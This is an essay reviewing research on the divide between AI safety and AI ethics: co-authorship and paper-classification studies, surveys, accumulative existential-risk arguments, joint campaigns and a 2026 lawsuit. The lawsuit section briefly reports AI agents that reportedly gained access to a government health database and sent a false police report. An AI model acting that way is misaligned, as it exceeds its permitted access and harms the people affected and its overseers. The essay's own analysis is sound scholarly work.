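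The headline figure therefore describes only people who have stayed in one field. The separation among them is real, since about half of their collaborations would have crossed the divide if they had chosen their partners at random. But 51% of the authors with at least two papers were mixed, meaning that their work matched both sides' vocabulary, and the two groups look much less isolated when these authors are counted.

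Roytburg and Miller also state in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their results table gives this figure for authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators appear on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the field labels, the figure was still 86.4%. A few well-connected people would appear on most of these chains however the authors were divided, so the result is weak evidence that links between safety and ethics are unusually fragile.

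The chains show that safety and ethics researchers are somewhat further apart than they would be by chance. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. However, only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers can do so, which means that by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

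All these figures depend on the keywords. "Robustness", "explainability" and "testing" are safety terms on Roytburg and Miller's list, while "deepfakes", "copyright" and "data privacy" are ethics terms. Someone who makes image classifiers less sensitive to noise can be counted as a safety researcher without having any opinion about superintelligence. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords wrongly flagged 41% of papers and the ethics keywords 56%. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, but Roytburg and Miller still used the keywords to sort the rest. Random sorting errors would make the fields look more mixed than they are, so the 83.1% figure could understate the true separation.

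The study also leaves out preprints and blog posts, where much safety research first appears. And researchers can read and use each other's work without writing a paper together.

### Silence and confrontation

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's field. They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. Half came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and the other half from an existing collection of safety papers, which they supplemented with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

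A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted scores of 3 and 4 as high and lower scores as low, so the two scores together give four modes of engagement. They left out 19 papers whose full text they couldn't find.

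| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: mentions both agendas but avoids their disagreements | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging: discusses the disagreements and looks for joint work | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation: tries to discredit the other side | High | Low | 32 |

Confrontation was rare in both fields, but more common in ethics papers (26 papers, or 1.48%) than in safety papers (6 papers, or 0.34%). This fits Häggström's impression that most calls for the other side to step back came from AI ethics. As an example of confrontation, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the argument by Raji and colleagues that fears of losing control assume AI works better than it often does. Ethics papers that mentioned AI safety were about as likely to build a bridge to it (4.8%) as to confront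 it (5.5%).

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but their scores can't show whether an omission was deliberate. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and many probably had no reason to. A study of bias in hiring software, for example, doesn't need to discuss agents that resist shutdown.

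Using a language model as judge adds some uncertainty. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where the reasons convinced them, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

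Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also checked only 100 of the papers that the model had first classed as disengaged. If the model had missed a confrontation in 1% of the rest, there would be about 33 more confrontational papers, roughly doubling the total. Even then, disengaged papers would outnumber confrontational ones by about 50 to 1. The finding that disengagement is far more common than confrontation is therefore secure for academic papers, though people may be more confrontational on social media and internet forums, which the study did not cover.

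*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Respondents from different disciplines largely agreed on how serious each of four possible harms was. They rated both human extinction and biased decisions as high risks, and thought biased decisions more imminent. The interviews suggest some practical reasons for the silence. One interviewee had trouble finding experts on the human side of AI to work with. Another, a doctoral student whose supervisor cared only about improving benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in" social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

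The cost of research also keeps researchers apart. One interviewee said a purely computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had to abandon a study with human participants that would have cost about $300,000. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines the least. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so their respondents were probably friendlier to the other community than most researchers are.

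### Problems both fields work on

The two fields often study the same faults in AI systems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risks and remedies they discussed, and found overlaps in subjects including interpretability, evaluation, governance and human values.

Both communities do interpretability research, which tries to explain why a model produces a particular output. Ethics researchers often want explanations that affected people can act on, such as what a rejected applicant would need to change. Safety researchers more often study a model's internal workings so that people can monitor and control it. The two fields share some tools, such as autoencoders, which are networks that compress information into simpler patterns. Ethics researchers use them to find bias, while safety researchers use them to find the concepts a model has learned. Roytburg and Miller suggest using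 the safety field's methods to audit systems for discrimination.

Evaluation is the most common subject among papers that engage or integrate with the other field, appearing in about three quarters of those from each side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote ethics researchers who complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. They also quote safety researchers who studied probes, tools meant to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. A probe may instead be detecting whether the statement contains a negation. In both cases, researchers risk measuring something easier than they intended, and a company can then advertise the result as evidence of safety or fairness.

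The two communities cooperate most on human values, but they also have some of their sharpest arguments there. Safety researchers develop methods for making a model follow people's preferences, while ethics researchers ask whose preferences it should follow. Moral reasoning features in about 31% of bridging papers and the same share of confrontational ones, but in only 10% of disengaged papers. A bridging paper might use a safety method to teach a model several moral outlooks. A confrontational paper is more likely to deny that one system can combine values people disagree about.

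Both fields want better international coordination on governance, but they have different concerns about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Safety researchers mostly worry about misuse, since a criminal can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. Ethics researchers pay more attention to accountability and power. If a few companies keep their models closed, everyone else depends on those companies' prices and decisions. A ban on releasing the weights of the most capable models could therefore reduce one field's main concern while adding to the other's. Better interpretability tools would help both fields, but a government considering such a ban may have to choose which danger to reduce.

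Safeguards can conflict too. Methods for reducing toxic language have made some models more biased against marginalised groups. Researchers who test only for toxicity would judge such a model safer, and those who test only for bias might never learn what caused the bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend systematic studies of how each field's safeguards affect the other's. Few people seem to be doing such studies. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with about a fifth of disengaged papers.

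Papers that engage or integrate with the other field seldom reject particular risks or remedies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, record the position such papers took each time they discussed a risk or remedy. Of the 1,254 positions it recorded, 71% were endorsements, 26% were endorsements with conditions, and 1.4% were rejections. No human independently checked this coding, and a general endorsement of "better evaluation" is easy to give. The result still suggests that the two communities disagree mostly about priorities and framing, and much less about whether the other side's problems exist.

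### Can present harms build towards catastrophe?

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* also connects the two fields. It separates sudden "decisive" catastrophes from gradual "accumulative" ones, and compares the gradual kind to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals can break into homes through internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Disinformation from before the blackout makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, all without any AI system trying to take over.

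One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but it is also evidence against the rest of the scenario, because societies recovered despite widespread misinformation. An existential catastrophe requires a collapse nobody can recover from, and connectedness alone doesn't explain why recovery would fail.

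Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a more modest claim in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. A risk factor makes some other catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to, even if it could not destroy humanity itself. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it might lead governments to develop or use worse weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI already contributes to several such factors. For instance, competition between states or companies, already a problem, could lead developers to neglect safety when they build much more capable systems, which would increase the risk of losing control of them.

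They also connect disinformation to pandemics, through five steps that lead from fake recordings to a failed response. People who distrust the authorities are less likely to follow quarantine rules, wear masks or accept vaccines, and without that cooperation a government can do little against a deadly virus.

| Step | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Convincing fakes become common | Strong |
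| 2. People begin to doubt genuine recordings | Moderate; falsely denying a scandal worked against written reports but not against video |
| 3. This doubt makes people distrust health officials and reliable news | Weak |
| 4. In a pandemic, many people ignore warnings and refuse vaccines | Moderate; conspiracy theories about vaccines spread widely during Covid-19 |
| 5. The disease kills many more people than it otherwise would | Plausible, but depends on the disease |

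The third step is the weakest. Someone who doubts every clip online may still trust a family doctor, and might rely more on familiar institutions because strangers' videos have become useless. Americans were also losing faith in their institutions before AI could produce convincing video, and conspiracy theories about Covid-19 vaccines didn't need deepfakes to spread. Even if distrust ruined the response to a future pandemic, AI might have contributed little of that distrust. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe plausible causes but don't measure the size of their effects.

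A small effect could still matter. Suppose distrust caused by AI raised the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone from 1% to 1.1%. Removing that distrust would save 8 million lives on average in a world of 8 billion people. Superintelligence-risk researchers defend their own work with the same kind of arithmetic, but in both cases nobody can measure a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. Present-harms researchers who doubt such calculations about superintelligence can't consistently rely on them here.

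The accumulative argument also wouldn't support all the work that present-harms researchers do. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social harm has existential implications. The argument would make it urgent to defend power grids from cyberattack, but correcting one tenant's false arrest record would do almost nothing to prevent a collapse. The case for helping that tenant has to rest on the injustice itself, as Loi and colleagues argue.

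Kasirzadeh concludes that governments should guard against a decisive catastrophe through central control of the most advanced AI, somewhat like the control of nuclear weapons. For an accumulative catastrophe, they should have many regulators who each watch one part of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses that could bring down several banks. A country could do both, but nobody has yet worked out the warning thresholds needed to watch for accumulated damage.

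### Joint campaigns and a lawsuit

Campaigners cooperated more readily than academics in 2026. In March, organisations from across civil society endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies and a group of Christian leaders. They also include the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign against the development of uncontrollable AI. Hardin (2026) announced the declaration for the Future of Life Institute in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* and emphasised that both conservatives and progressives supported it.

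Some consumer groups have also adopted the language of existential risk. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations described the risks of the most advanced systems as "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential". The signatories included Common Sense Media, best known for advising parents about media, and Common Cause, which works on elections and government ethics. In October, Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that the group Guardrails Action was threatening "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who would not commit to safety regulation.

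In the most ambitious joint action, four non-profits sued in San Francisco on 12 November to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes the plaintiffs as online safety and consumer advocacy groups. One of them, Public Citizen, has campaigned for decades on subjects such as drug safety and money in politics, while another, the Alliance for Secure AI, concentrates on the most advanced AI systems.

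Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is based on a California law against unfair competition. It begins with what AI agents have reportedly already done, such as gaining access to an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs then quote leaders of the AI companies on the danger of what they are building, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly".

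Critics such as Lennard have treated such warnings as a distraction that serves the companies. The plaintiffs say the warnings are correct and use them as evidence against the companies. People who worry mainly about hacked health records and those who worry mainly about extinction can both support this case, because they want the same court order.

The alliance depends on that order being useful to both sides. A halt to new models would do little for people harmed by older software that screens tenants or detects welfare fraud. The complaint opens with break-ins and false reports by advanced AI agents, the present harms closest to loss of control. A lawsuit about biased hiring tools would probably attract fewer of the same allies.

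### The case for keeping the fields separate

Roytburg and Miller want much closer integration. They propose joint conference sessions, mixed review panels, and some events where technical researchers and social scientists would have to write papers together. They want this partly to save effort, but also because they think two isolated fields each give governments an incomplete account of what makes AI safe. They cite international reports that focus on technical control and largely neglect fairness.

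Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour cooperation on specific problems but are less sure that the communities or their philosophies should merge. Separate groups can follow different lines of research without agreeing on a compromise, and if one group's assumptions are wrong, the other's work survives. Silence between the groups also has some advantages, because it lets people finish technical work without first settling a political argument. Confrontation can be useful too when it reveals whose evidence a field takes seriously and who funds it.

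A merger might also favour the richer side. One researcher Bo and colleagues interviewed said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and felt that the conference meant to unite the fields still reflected safety more than ethics. If such a conference decided which methods count as proper research, it could push out interviews and fieldwork with people AI has harmed. Bo and colleagues also warn of "human-washing", in which technical researchers add a few human participants to a study to make it look more valid.

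These are good objections to a single field with one set of standards, but much weaker ones to joint work on a particular problem. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that tests whether a model can resist jailbreaks and treat different groups fairly at the same time. This would reveal conflicts like the one between reducing toxic language and avoiding bias. Its builders wouldn't have to agree on when superintelligence will arrive or whether it will be dangerous.
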